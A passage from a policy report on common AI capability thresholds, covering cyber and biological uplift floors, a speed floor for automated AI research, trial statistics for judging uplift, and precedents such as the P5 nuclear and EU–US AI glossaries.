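To bring the harm below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. Vetting does this in the estimate only because the authors assume it works extremely well. For example, they assume it lets through 0.9% of the harm from attacks on large companies. If it let through 5%, the total would be about $1.05 billion.

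The paper presents these percentages as audit targets, and an institute could use them that way. It would ask a developer how often people pass vetting under false names, how often criminals take over approved accounts and how often users get round the safeguards. The answers, some of which may not be public, would show whether a trusted-access programme actually restricts access.

### Why there is no floor for biology

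Developers' lower thresholds for biological weapons are more alike than their cyber thresholds, so wording should be easier to agree on. The obstacle is a lack of evidence from tests. Anterola and colleagues found no biology test that still challenges leading models, has been validated by several bodies, and covers the whole path from planning to attack.

Each available test fails at least one of these conditions. Leading models score about 52% on one virology test, where experts average about 22%. This test isn't saturated, and more than one developer uses it, but it covers only part of the path. Models have saturated a set of written questions about the planning stage. Anthropic's trials with human participants come closest to covering the whole path, but they have small samples and other groups can't repeat them.

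The baseline is a harder problem. Researchers can check a cyber estimate against breach reports and crime surveys, and correct it. Sophisticated biological attacks have almost never happened in modern times, so there are no similar records to check estimates against. Experts can still estimate the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm from a successful attack, and a good procedure can show how far they disagree.

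A high test score is also hard to convert into a chance that an attack will succeed. The paper treats an attack as a series of stages that must all succeed, so the overall chance is the product of the chances at each stage. Most tests measure knowledge, but the hardest stages also need materials and practical skill. A model could therefore greatly improve someone's knowledge and still leave the attack very unlikely to succeed. The paper warns that automation is weakening the practical barriers, so success may not remain this unlikely.

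They describe what a floor might look like once the evidence exists. Experts would estimate how much AI improves the chance of success at each stage, and a computer would combine their estimates many times to reflect the uncertainty. A model would cross the floor if the 90th percentile of the results was a large enough improvement, such as a doubling of the overall success rate. This rule is cautious because a chance of just over one in ten that the model had caused such an improvement would be enough.

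The paper adds that the improvement must be concentrated in the hardest stages, because gains elsewhere would leave the overall chance unchanged. Its own formula doesn't support this. If a project has three stages with success chances of 20%, 10% and 1%, its overall chance is 0.02%. If AI raises the first stage alone to 80%, the overall chance becomes 0.08%, four times as high. A rule that covered only the hardest stage would miss this increase.

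In absolute terms, however, the chance has risen by only 6 in 10,000. An absolute measure may have been intended, but a doubling is a relative one. Anyone drafting a biological floor would have to choose between limiting the relative increase and limiting the absolute increase, since the two limits can lead to opposite conclusions.

The method still lacks estimates for each stage from a panel that several developers and institutes accept. A consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI is working on this problem for the EU. Until it or another group succeeds, institutes can use the method to decide what to measure, but not to set a common minimum.

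### Three thresholds for automated AI research

AI systems that do AI research could make every other danger arrive sooner, and could leave people less time to understand new models. There is no single route from this to harm, so Anterola and colleagues measure the speed of progress instead. The developers' thresholds already refer to speed:

- Anthropic's threshold, as worded in April 2026, applies if the company observes or expects "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities" compared with progress without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling.
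- Google DeepMind's applies when developers have used a model to speed up their work, "resulting in AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates".
- OpenAI's applies to a model that causes a generational improvement in "1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", "sustainably for several months".

Anthropic explains that doubling the rate means making two years' normal progress in one. This is different from making researchers twice as productive, because twice the work doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

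The proposed minimum is progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. It is intended to be a threshold that all three companies have in effect already accepted. It is based on OpenAI's threshold, which was chosen because it takes the most advanced capabilities to reach, with "several months" read as three. Google DeepMind's wording has no number, so it is compatible with almost any choice.

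Anthropic's threshold and the floor both involve 12 months of extra progress. A company that moves at twice the normal rate for a year makes 24 months' progress in 12, and one that moves at five times the normal rate for three months makes 15 months' progress in three. The paper shows that the two gains are equal whether capabilities grow by a constant amount or a constant percentage.

The match depends on reading "several months" as three. If OpenAI meant six, its threshold would require 24 extra months, and the floor would be stricter than anything the company had accepted. The match also assumes that the normal rate was the same in 2024, OpenAI's reference year, as it was over 2018–2024, the period Anthropic once used.

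Even when the extra progress is equal, the two thresholds don't catch the same cases:

| Speed compared with trend | How long it lasts | Progress made | Extra progress | Meets Anthropic's doubling test | Crosses the proposed floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 months | 24 months | 12 months | Yes | No |
| 4 times | 12 months | 48 months | 36 months | Yes | No |
| 5 times | 3 months | 15 months | 12 months | Yes, if the rest of the year is at trend | Yes |

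A company that made four years' progress in one would stay below the floor, even though its extra progress was three times what the floor requires. Institutes could avoid this by limiting extra progress directly, for example to 12 months' worth in any year. This would catch all three cases in the table. OpenAI would have to accept a stricter limit than its own, but a large acceleration would no longer stay below the floor just because it was steady.

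### Measuring the speed of progress

Anterola and colleagues propose measuring progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Its maintainers can add harder tests as models approach the maximum score on the old ones. An evaluator takes two of a company's leading models, at least three months apart, and divides the difference in their scores by the time between them. If the result is at least five times the baseline rate, the company has crossed the floor.

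Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the index, estimates recent progress at about 14 to 15 points a year. On that baseline, a company would have to gain 70 to 75 points a year, or about 18 points in a single quarter.

Mythos Preview did not cross the floor in a test that used Anthropic's own version of the index, whose scores aren't comparable with Epoch's. It scored 161, while Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145. The 16-point gain is equivalent to 43.6 points a year, which is 2.7 times the baseline of 16.4 points a year at which Anthropic's models improved between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to cross the floor.

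The baseline in this example comes from only two models, although the paper recommends fitting a trend to many. The paper also leaves open whether the baseline period should be 2024 alone or 2018–2024. This choice could change the result, because Mythos Preview would have crossed the floor with a baseline of 8.7 points a year or less, and the longer period would give a lower baseline if progress was slower before 2024. Institutes would have to choose the period in advance and keep it. If they updated it regularly, a steady acceleration would raise the baseline along with the score, and companies might never cross the floor.

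The measurement can't show why progress sped up. A company could cross the common floor by buying far more computing power, without automating any research, and still be under both OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds, which require AI to be a cause. The paper argues in response that very fast progress calls for extra safeguards whatever its cause. This is reasonable, but it goes further than the texts from which the paper derives the floor.

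### A trigger that comes after the event

The most serious objection to the speed floor is that a company crosses it only after the acceleration has happened. The gain between two models comes from work done before the newer one existed. By the time an institute can measure that gain, the company has the newer model to help with its research, so the next gain may come faster. If progress continued at five times the normal rate and an institute took two months to verify the result, the company would make another ten months' worth of normal progress in that time.

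Anterola and colleagues accept that the floor is backward-looking, and consider this a reason every company should be willing to adopt it. That may help in negotiations, but it makes the floor a poor safeguard. If the purpose is to have protections in place before research speeds up, a company that waits until it crosses the floor will act too late.

Anthropic's wording deals with this better because it covers a doubling that the company expects as well as one it has observed. The company relied on such expectations when it determined in November 2026 that it had met the threshold. The common floor does not cover expected doublings, perhaps because a forecast is harder for an outsider to check than a test score.

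A lower reporting level would give earlier warning without relying on forecasts. For example, institutes could ask companies to report when progress reached twice the trend and to strengthen safeguards when it reached five times the trend. Mythos Preview would have triggered a report in April, seven months before Anthropic's determination. The report would give institutes a reason to ask whether AI had caused the speed-up, though it wouldn't prove that it had.

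Secrecy could delay the trigger further. The preferred starting point for the count is the date when a model becomes available inside the company, but often only the release date is public. If a company held back a model, the interval between releases would lengthen and progress would look slower. This is a realistic concern. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers from leading developers, universities and elsewhere, held in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected developers to keep models that can speed up AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected public release. Some thought a company would not want to give its competitors such a tool, or would rather use its limited computing power for its own research.

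### Whether self-improvement can be defined

Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks, but they were divided on whether red lines would help. Field and colleagues defined a red line for them as a limit that, if crossed, should trigger a big response from developers or governments.

Part of the difficulty is that "self-improvement" has no clear boundary. A statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing says that no AI system should "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". But AI development already includes automatic optimisation, for instance by the compilers that turn code into machine instructions. Read literally, a ban on self-improvement could cover routine work.

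A more precise definition has its own drawback. A forecasting researcher told the interviewers, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it is meant to prevent. For example, an institute can apply the speed floor using only scores and dates, without defining self-improvement, but a company could cross it by buying computing power. A company could also automate most of its research and still stay below the floor, progressing at four times the normal rate.

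The researchers also worried about timing. One feared that a limit would hold back useful work if set too early and be useless when needed if set too late. Another, at a leading developer, thought that AI might reach almost any threshold chosen now without much consequence, making the threshold look "pretty silly" in hindsight. A third called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", because a crude rule is easy to see and hard to argue with.

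Many of those who doubted red lines preferred transparency, and five clearly favoured it over fixed thresholds, often without being asked about it. They suggested requiring companies to report how far they had automated their research and giving outsiders more information about models used only internally. These measures would also help institutes apply a speed floor, which requires knowing when a company's internal models became available and how they score. A working group could therefore seek agreement on reporting first, even if its members disagreed about where to set the floor.

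The interviews show the range of objections better than they show how common each one is. The interviewers didn't choose people at random, and they heard from 25 of the 182 they invited. The interviews also took place before Mythos Preview and the other models of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

### The Berkeley alternative

Researchers at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity reached a biological threshold by starting from outcomes that society should not tolerate, rather than from developers' texts. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments should set "good, not perfect" thresholds before harm occurs. The researchers doubt that anyone can estimate the risk of rare catastrophes precisely enough to set a threshold, because such estimates rest on debatable assumptions and usually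 span a very wide range. The cyber estimate, which can range from $0.55 billion to $164 billion, supports their doubt.

They recommend acting when the increase in risk is "substantial", before it becomes severe, to leave a margin for error. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model would cross the line if it were "substantially more useful than baseline sources" such as the internet, scientific literature and technical manuals. An institute could start using this threshold without knowing how often attacks would succeed or how many people they would kill.

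Raman and colleagues also suggest that it may make sense to draw a firm line earlier for these weapons than for cyberattacks, because physical defences take longer and cost more to build than software fixes. Anterola and colleagues instead ended up with a floor for cyberattacks and none for biological weapons, because they went by the available evidence. If institutes wait for evidence as good as that for cyberattacks, they will wait longest to draw a line for the danger that is hardest to defend against.

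The two approaches also place the burden of proof differently. Under the cyber floor, an evaluator has to show that a model can complete the attack. Under one option in the Berkeley paper, the evaluator has to show that the model is safe enough, with the upper end of the confidence interval for uplift below the threshold. If the interval includes the threshold, the evaluator should collect more data. A small, inconclusive trial would therefore leave a model under the cyber floor but would not clear it under the Berkeley option.

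The weakness of the Berkeley thresholds is the word "substantial", which Raman and colleagues define only as greater than detectable. They also leave the numbers in some of their model thresholds as "x%" and "y%". Two institutes could easily disagree about whether a 30% improvement in the quality of participants' plans was substantial, even though Raman and colleagues say that evaluators with the same resources should reach the same verdict. The cyber floor may have faults, but it gives both institutes the same event to look for.

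They also differ on who should set the limits. Raman and colleagues argue that companies can't do this on their own, because companies, governments and whole countries tolerate different levels of risk. The speed floor relies entirely on companies' existing policies and takes the least demanding one. This makes it easier to adopt, but a company could weaken the common floor by weakening its own policy before the negotiations. Institutes could guard against this by using the policies in force on a fixed past date.

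The Berkeley centre has since moved towards quantitative thresholds. In their paper on cyber thresholds, Jackson and colleagues call for these and propose calculating risk with Bayesian networks. These are diagrams of causes and effects in which each probability depends on earlier ones, and analysts can update them as test results and incident reports arrive. For instance, a network could represent stolen passwords leading to ransomware, whereas Anterola and colleagues treat the two as separate crimes and list this as a limitation of their model. But a network needs many probabilities, which experts find hard to estimate well. The Berkeley researchers used theirs to study phishing and did not propose a single definitive threshold.

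For biology, a working group could adopt a threshold in the Berkeley form as a provisional floor while the panel estimates are missing. It would first have to decide which sources count as the baseline, how large an improvement is substantial, and whether an inconclusive trial counts for or against the model.

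## Writing one entry and testing it on real data

A working group would record decisions like these in a glossary entry. The entry is usable only if two institutes applying it to the same evidence reach the same verdict.

The nine-field template below was created for this report and is not an existing standard. The right-hand column contains a draft entry for biology, where there is still no common minimum, with one field left blank for now. A working group would have to decide who approves the final text.

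| Field | What it settles | Draft entry |
|---|---|---|
| Term | The name all parties use | Significant uplift to novices in biology |
| Assumed user | Whose performance counts | An adult working alone, with no more than two weeks of hands-on laboratory experience |
| Baseline | What the comparison group may use | The internet on the date of the test, without language models |
| Outcome counted | What a participant has to achieve | Completing a fixed sequence of harmless practice tasks in a fixed time |
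| Level | How much uplift is significant | The success rate with AI is at least double the rate without it |
| Accepted evidence | What may support a verdict | A randomised trial of named model versions with safety filters off, with assessors who don't know who had AI |
| Rule for unclear results | What happens when the evidence is inconclusive | To be chosen |
| Date of review | When the entry lapses unless renewed | Six months after adoption |
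| Left to each country | What the entry doesn't decide | What a developer must do after a crossing, and whether to set a stricter level |

The draft names no agent, method or laboratory step, so anyone could publish it. Specialists would have to choose the practice tasks and could keep the details in a restricted annex.

Doubling is a convenient threshold, but it has not been proven to mark the point of danger. The developers' own wording contains no number that the draft could use. The draft takes its assumed user and baseline from a real trial so that the trial's results can be used to test it.

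### The trial

In summer 2025, the non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory near Boston. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest public trial of its kind. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. The other 76 could use the internet, but with AI tools blocked. Everyone first received four hours of training in using language models.

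The participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks were deliberately unconnected and used materials chosen for safety. Nobody taught the participants how to do them, and the assessors didn't know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was whether a person completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). AI therefore showed no benefit on this measure, but nine successes are too few to draw a firm conclusion from. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

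Other measures were more favourable to AI. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant across all participants. More of its members also reached each of 21 intermediate steps, out of the 22 that the researchers tracked.

The researchers then fitted a statistical model that combined the evidence from all five tasks. They estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task to 1.42 times the rate without it. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% chance that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished the core tasks.

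### Three rules, two verdicts

The draft entry sets the level at a doubling, and the interval from 0.74 to 2.62 includes both a doubling and no uplift at all. The verdict therefore depends on the field left blank. Here are three rules that a working group might reasonably write there:

- **Any uplift:** the model is over the threshold if it more likely than not gives some uplift. Hong and colleagues put the chance of a ratio above 1 at 85.5%, so the model is over.
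- **Best estimate:** the model is over if the best estimate is at least double. The estimate is 1.42, so the model is not over.
- **Not excluded:** the model is over if the evidence cannot exclude a doubling. The interval extends to 2.62, so the model is over.

The any-uplift rule is a poor choice because it ignores how high the success rate is. In a large enough trial, a model that raised the rate from 6.6% to 6.7% would cross the threshold.

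The other two rules set different thresholds for how likely a doubling must be. A best estimate of 2 means roughly a 50% chance that the true ratio is at least 2. A 95% interval leaves 2.5% of the probability above its upper end, so a doubling is "not excluded" if its chance is above 2.5%.

The chance for this trial can be worked out approximately from the published interval. The calculation assumes that the ratio is log-normal, meaning that its natural logarithm follows a bell curve:

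1. The logarithms of 0.74 and 2.62 are −0.301 and 0.963. The centre of the curve is halfway between them, at 0.331.
2. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the centre. One standard deviation is therefore (0.963 + 0.301) ÷ 3.92 = 0.323.
3. The logarithm of 2 is 0.693, which is (0.693 − 0.331) ÷ 0.323 = 1.12 standard deviations above the centre.
4. About 13% of a bell curve lies beyond that point.

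The chance of at least a doubling is therefore about 13%. The approximation seems sound, since the same curve gives an 85% chance of any uplift, almost exactly the published figure. The 13% is well below the best-estimate rule's cut-off but well above the not-excluded rule's, so two institutes using different rules could agree on every number in the trial and still give opposite verdicts.

### Changing what counts as success

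The outcome field can also change the verdict. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on computer-based biology problems rather than laboratory work. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison.

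| Outcome and analysis | Ratio with AI to without (95% interval) | Any uplift | Best estimate | Not excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core laboratory tasks, simple count | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | Not over | Not over | Over |
| Core laboratory tasks, statistical model | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) | Over | Not over | Over |
| Typical laboratory task, statistical model | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) | Over | Not over | Over |
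| Accuracy on computer-based problems | 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) | Over | Over | Over |

The two studies used models of about the same age, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so model generation is unlikely to explain the gap. The people and study designs also differed, but the most obvious difference is that one study tested answering questions and the other tested carrying out the work.

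The entry should accept either laboratory results or computer-based tests as evidence for a verdict, but not both. For a threshold about making something, laboratory results are more direct evidence of the danger. Computer-based tests are much quicker to repeat, so institutes could still use them to decide which models need a laboratory trial.

The first two rows concern the same people and tasks. The simple count favours the internet group, but the statistical model favours AI because it also uses data from the other tasks, where AI seemed to help. An entry therefore has to specify both the outcome and the analysis before the trial begins.

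### What the trial can't show about 2026 models

No randomised laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models was publicly known at the start of December 2026. The newest models in Active Site's trial were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which participants received only in the later weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do.

Better models might change the result a great deal or hardly at all, depending on what held the participants back. If the obstacle was manual skill, better advice may not help much. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource, which suggests that they needed to see the work done. But the models also often gave participants wrong genetic sequences and materials for one of the core tasks. SecureBio and the research organisation RAND analysed the participants' transcripts and found that incorrect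 advice was frequent, according to *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, a Homeland Security News Wire digest of recent articles. A newer model that made fewer such mistakes could give much more uplift, even to people with no more manual skill.

The participants may also have got less out of the models than a determined person would. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. But people who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check for a link.

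Forecasters expect little change from one year to the next. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virology experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions). After learning the 2025 results, the median respondent expected 7% of an AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. Both figures are less than double the 6.6% that the internet group achieved in 2025. These forecasts deserve caution because, before the results came out, the median respondent had predicted 27% success with AI and 12% without.

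The entry will have to be reviewed before the evidence is perfect. In a post published by METR (2026), one of the trial's authors recommends running such trials about every six months and using quicker tests for models released in between. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, and four people worked on it for over a year. The author considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money.

The UK may have a place to run a repeat trial. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the country has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. If the lab ran trials that informed thresholds, it would need to keep the companies from influencing the verdicts. Active Site's trial is one precedent. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund it and sat on its advisory board but had no authority over its design.

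### Precautionary classification in practice

Since 2025, developers have applied something close to the not-excluded rule to their lower biological thresholds. Anterola and colleagues record that in May 2025 Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as over the company's threshold for existing weapons after failing to rule the capability out. OpenAI took the same approach to GPT-5 that summer. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that Google also strengthened its precautions in 2025, when none of the three companies could still rule out that its models would help people with little scientific background.

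Companies kept making these classifications after the trial was published in February 2026. In April, OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High in biology, and Anthropic kept Claude Opus 4.7 over its lower threshold. Both decisions are defensible, since neither model existed during the trial. They also show how hard it is to drop a precautionary classification when new models arrive faster than trials can test them. Four new leading models came out while Active Site's trial was running.

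Anthropic has also used a signal that works like the best-estimate rule. It decided before its trials with experts to look for a doubling of participants' protocol scores. Claude Opus 4 reached 1.82 times the score without AI, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 1.97. Anterola and colleagues point out that these trials were small and reported without intervals, so the differences may be noise. Best estimates of 1.97 and 2.03 are practically the same evidence, but this kind of rule treats them differently.

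The developers' version of precaution is looser than the not-excluded rule in that their thresholds don't state how small a chance has to be before they can ignore it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what evidence would end the precaution. A common entry could specify a cutoff.

### False alarms and misses

The not-excluded rule produces many false alarms when trials are small. Suppose that 6.6% of people succeeded whether or not they used AI. On a simple count of successes, a trial the size of Active Site's would still fail to exclude a doubling about four times in five. To have an 80% chance of excluding it, researchers would need about 460 people in each group, or six times as many participants in total as Active Site's trial had.

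The best-estimate rule errs in the other direction. If a model truly doubled the success rate, the estimate would fall below 2 by chance in about half of all trials, and the rule would then clear a model that had reached the agreed level.

Which error matters more depends on what each would cost. Acting on a given chance of a doubling is worthwhile if

chance of a doubling × cost of a miss > chance of no doubling × cost of a false alarm

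At a 13% chance, precaution is justified if a miss is at least 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm (0.87 ÷ 0.13). The cut-off in the best-estimate rule implies that the two errors are equally bad, while the cut-off in the not-excluded rule implies that a miss is 39 times as bad (0.975 ÷ 0.025). Few officials who chose between the phrases "best estimate" and "cannot be excluded" would realise that they were also choosing between these ratios.

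The survey by Parry and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much a miss could matter. They asked about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. The median forecast was 0.3% if a future trial found success rates of 5% both with and without AI, and 0.7% if it found 25% with AI and 5% without.

If the risk rises in a straight line between those two points, an increase from 5% to 10% adds 0.1 percentage points to it. For an outbreak that only just met the definition, the expected loss would be 100 lives or $1 billion in a year. Against a $1 billion loss, precaution at a 13% chance would be worthwhile if a false alarm cost less than about $150 million. The not-excluded rule's cut-off of 2.5% would be right if a false alarm cost about $26 million, and the best-estimate rule would be right only if it cost $1 billion.

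These sums illustrate the method, but their result is uncertain. The middle half of the original forecasts for 2028 ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The definition also includes accidental releases, and the sums assume that safeguards on one model would remove all of the added risk. A severe pandemic could do far more damage than the minimum, which would strengthen the case for precaution.

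There appears to be no published estimate of how much harm a false alarm does. It affects scientists, whose legitimate questions a model refuses to answer, and developers, who have to build filters or delay a release. In its post, METR argues for building safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, partly because early use lets developers reduce wrongful refusals. A false alarm does little harm to a developer that already has working filters and only has to keep them on, but it could prevent a company that wants to publish its model's weights from releasing the model at all.

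But a miss is also worse for open weights, which a developer can't recall. METR's author accepts some months of higher risk for a hosted model if misuse is unlikely, because the developer can tighten its safeguards after the next trial.

### The entry after the test

The draft needs changes to three fields. The outcome field should base the verdict on completion of the whole core sequence. Progress through the intermediate steps could justify repeating the trial sooner, but it should not count as crossing the red line, because many people who get further still fail to complete the sequence.

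The evidence field should require researchers to commit to a statistical analysis in advance and run a pilot. The pilot would show whether enough people in the comparison group succeed for a full trial to be informative. If too few do, the researchers should recruit more people or allow more time.

The blank field should contain a probability instead of a phrase. For example, a hosted model could be over the threshold if the chance of at least a doubling exceeds 10%, and an open-weight model if it exceeds 2.5%. By the same approximation as before, the statistical model gives a 7% chance of a doubling on the core tasks. The models of mid-2025 would then have stayed below the threshold as hosted services but crossed it if their developers had published the weights. A country more worried than others about a miss could choose a lower percentage, and everyone could see how much more cautious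 it was.

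## Glossaries that governments have agreed before

Governments have sometimes agreed on what terms mean even when they could not agree on limits. Four attempts are relevant to AI red lines: a nuclear glossary by the five recognised nuclear powers, an AI glossary by the EU and the US, parallel AI glossaries by American and Chinese experts, and an exchange of cyber terms among the members of a European security organisation. Unlike the draft entry for biology, none of them had to produce a verdict on a particular weapon or system.

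### The nuclear powers' glossary

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, known to diplomats as the P5: China, France, Russia, the UK and the US. Their *Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* grew out of unofficial work by scientists. In 2008, an American committee and a Chinese one published a Chinese–English glossary of nuclear security with about 1,000 terms. The National Academies, the American body behind the project, credit it with leading to the governments' own glossary.

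The P5 set up their working group in 2011. They wanted to make their consultations on nuclear matters more efficient, according to a joint statement reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). China coordinated the work, and the first edition of the glossary came out in 2015.

The second phase began in January 2019, when the five met in Beijing after a two-year pause. The European Leadership Network (2019) reports that they agreed to support China's leadership of the glossary. The working group met four times over the next 13 months and finished in 2021. In their foreword, the P5 (2022) say they worked step by step and by consensus, which means any of the five could block a definition. The second edition has 60 terms, each defined in English, Chinese, French and Russian.

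Most of this edition is technical. Strategic policy takes up just over two of its 66 pages, compared with 14 for the safeguards that the International Atomic Energy Agency applies to nuclear material. The policy section has only three entries. To "de-target" is to stop aiming missiles at any state's territory in peacetime. "Nuclear declaratory policy" is the policy on nuclear forces that a state announces publicly. "Positive security assurances" are promises to help a state without nuclear weapons if someone uses or threatens to use them against it.

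The five could define all three terms without disclosing when any of them would use a nuclear weapon. The section has no entry for the opposite assurance, a promise not to use nuclear weapons against states that have none. It has no entry for deterrence either, although BASIC (2013), a British think tank, had welcomed the project partly as a chance for the five to think about it together. An AI glossary could avoid disputes in the same way. If it defined a capability threshold as "a level at which a developer has announced extra safeguards", every developer could accept the definition without changing what it does.

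Working in four languages helped to show where the meanings of words overlap. In Russian, the heading for "reentry vehicle", the part of a missile that carries a weapon back through the atmosphere, is *boyegolovka*. The entry on dismantling nuclear warheads uses the same noun for the warhead. A Russian and an American could therefore agree on what to count, yet each expect to count something different. The foreword also varies between languages. The English text refers to "60 new terms", while the Chinese refers to 60 entries in total. Both are correct only if the second edition repeats nothing from the first.

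The P5 added a disclaimer that the glossary has "no legal status", does not change the meaning of any term in a treaty or national law, and does not commit any state to a negotiating position. The disclaimer made the glossary easier to sign, but also to ignore. The P5 (2021) submitted the second edition to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in a paper dated 31 December 2021, eight weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. There is no well-known account of officials using it to interpret nuclear threats during the war, when shared terms might have been especially useful.

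Arms control specialists have given the glossary qualified praise. BASIC called it a positive step, but found "very little evidence" of what four years of P5 meetings had achieved, because the talks were so secretive. In the European Leadership Network's *Overcoming disunity* (2020), Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, counted the agreed definitions among the decade's achievements but said there was still room for further action.

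### The EU–US terminology

The EU and the US worked much faster. In December 2022 their Trade and Technology Council, a forum for ministers and officials, published a roadmap on AI risk. *The US-EU Trade and Technology Council's Joint AI Roadmap Provides Practical Steps* (2022) includes "harm" and "risk threshold" among the terms the two sides planned to define. About six months later they presented a first edition of the glossary, with 65 terms.

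The introduction to the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* describes how experts chose and defined the terms. They asked whether a term was essential to understanding a risk-based approach to AI, and whether defining it would help the EU and the US cooperate. They then looked for existing definitions from each side, listed them side by side with their sources, and added a final version. When only one side had a definition, they generally adopted it.

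This layout lets readers see which side's definition was adopted. For "safety", the EU column has a definition concerning accidents in machine learning, by Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, and colleagues. The experts instead chose the American column's definition, from an international standard, under which a system should not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. For "reliability", they chose the EU's version.

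The final definition of "trustworthy AI" keeps both sides' wording, joining the EU's three components (lawful, ethical and robust) to an American list of characteristics such as "secure and resilient". Joining two definitions is a quick way to agree, but readers can't tell whether a system has to satisfy both. If a red line were defined this way, they couldn't tell whether a model that met only one of the definitions had crossed it.

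The column headings also make some definitions look more official than they are. The American definition of "model training", for example, comes from C3.ai, a software company.

The experts left 41 terms out of the first edition and listed them as "pending" because legislators or other institutions were still working on them. These include risk, harm, misuse, incident and artificial intelligence. "Validation" is also listed as pending, even though the same document defines it. "Risk threshold", the term in the roadmap closest to a red line, is not among the 65 definitions or the 41 pending terms.

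For the second edition, published in April 2024, the EU and the US invited comments for four weeks and received 34 contributions. Six experts, three of them from the American standards agency NIST, reviewed the comments and discarded those about pending terms. Nobody had commented on 24 of the original terms, which the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's experts took as evidence of "an emerging consensus", though silence from so few contributors is weak evidence of one.

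The experts amended 24 of the 65 definitions less than a year after publishing them. They also added 13 terms, four of which correspond to items on the pending list: AI system, training data, deep fake and the life cycle of an AI system. The experts were able to settle these four by taking or adapting existing definitions from the EU's AI Act or the OECD.

Risk and harm remained undefined. Unfinished legislation cannot fully explain why risk was left out, because the AI Act, which the experts were quoting, defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The experts may have been reluctant to make an EU legal definition look as if it had American approval. In the introduction to the first edition, they had written that they did not want to interfere with legislation.

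Nextgov's *US, EU update shared AI taxonomy, unveil new research alliance* (2024) described the update as part of an effort to create uniform AI terminology. But Science|Business reported doubts about the Council's effectiveness and suggestions that its April meeting might be the last if Donald Trump became president again. No third edition is publicly known, and there is little sign that regulators have relied on the first two. Where the glossary and the AI Act share wording, the experts had copied it from the Act.

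### The American and Chinese glossaries

The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University (Tsinghua CISS) have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). In a discussion published by Brookings (2025), a speaker recalled participants realising early on that they needed shared definitions to understand each other precisely.

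The working group originally planned a joint glossary. Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Holds the 2nd Meeting of the Terminology Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that the members discussed 25 overlapping entries by video in September 2023 and agreed to work towards publishing the glossary. By February 2024, when they met in Munich to discuss the first six terms, they had changed their approach. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that they compared the definitions that their governments' agencies had published, rather than looking for a "lowest common denominator".

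The result was two glossaries, released in August 2024. Each side writes and reviews its own entries, so neither can veto the other's. The American experts draw on government publications where they can, but stress in Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) that none of their definitions is official. The Chinese group had 14 members, including two retired senior colonels and two professors from the National University of Defense Technology.

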